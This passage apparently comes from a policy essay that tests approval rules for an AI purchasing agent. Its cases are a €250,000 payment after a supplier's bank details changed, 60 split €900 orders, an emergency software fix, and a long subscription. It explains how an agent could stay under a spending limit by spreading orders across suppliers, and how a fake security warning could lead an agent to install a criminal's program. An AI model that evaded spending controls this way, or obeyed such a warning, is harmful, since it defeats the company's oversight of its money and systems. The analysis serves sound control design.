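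The second test is a €250,000 payment for a machine. The supplier is a regular one, but a week ago the company received an email saying that the supplier had changed banks. Under the standard, a careful company would phone the supplier. If a careless company didn't, an inspector might not find out until the money had gone to a thief. The rule guarantees that an employee sees the payment, but she may see only a familiar name and an expected price. The mixture gives people two chances to notice, once when the bank details change and again when the payment is due. As drafted, though, it doesn't require anyone to phone the supplier, so it needs another sentence requiring the approver to confirm new details with the supplier through a contact the company already had.

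In the third test, the agent places 60 orders of €900 with one supplier in a week, €54,000 in all. It may have an innocent reason, such as free delivery on small orders. The rule produces 60 approvals, each for an amount that looks reasonable, and possibly from several employees who never see the total. The standard covers the problem only if someone at the company thought to watch totals. Under the mixture, the agent has to stop at the twelfth order, which would bring the total to €10,800. But if it spreads the orders evenly over ten suppliers, it spends €5,400 with each and never reaches the limit. The drafter therefore needs a second limit on the agent's total spending, much like the €100 count in the payment standards.

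In the last test, the maker of the purchasing software warns at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that criminals are exploiting a flaw in it. The fix requires a €600 emergency support contract and a restart. Under the rule, the agent has to wait for an employee, perhaps until 8 a.m. on Monday, which would leave the flaw open for 29 hours. If the fix were free, the rule wouldn't apply because there would be no purchase, and the agent could restart the system in the middle of a working day.

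Under the standard, the agent can install the fix if the company decided beforehand that it may. The mixture also allows this, provided the company wrote its decision down and can restore the old version. If the fix permanently deletes old records, the mixture requires approval, so someone has to be on call. IMDA's advice to refuse an action when no supervisor can be reached is sensible for a payment, but refusing is dangerous here. Installing can be dangerous too, because criminals can use a fake security warning to get an agent to install their program. The company's plan should therefore limit the agent to fixes that it can verify came from the software's maker.

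| Test | Standard | Rule | Mixture as drafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €180 of tape | Agent buys | Employee approves | Agent buys |
| €250,000 to new bank details | Depends on the company | Employee approves, perhaps without checking the details | Two approvals, but no duty to phone |
| 60 orders of €900 | Caught if someone watches totals | 60 separate approvals | Stops at the twelfth, unless the agent spreads the orders |
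| Fix at 3 a.m. | Installed if the company planned for it | Waits for an employee | Installed if reversible and planned for |

With the extra sentence about phoning and the second spending limit, the mixed draft handles these four tests better than either of the others. It is also the longest, and a small firm might need a lawyer to follow it. Its list will have gaps nobody has thought of yet. For instance, the agent could sign a five-year software subscription at €900 a month. That would commit the company to €54,000, the same as the 60 small orders, but stay well below the monthly limit, so only the flexible half of the draft would cover it.
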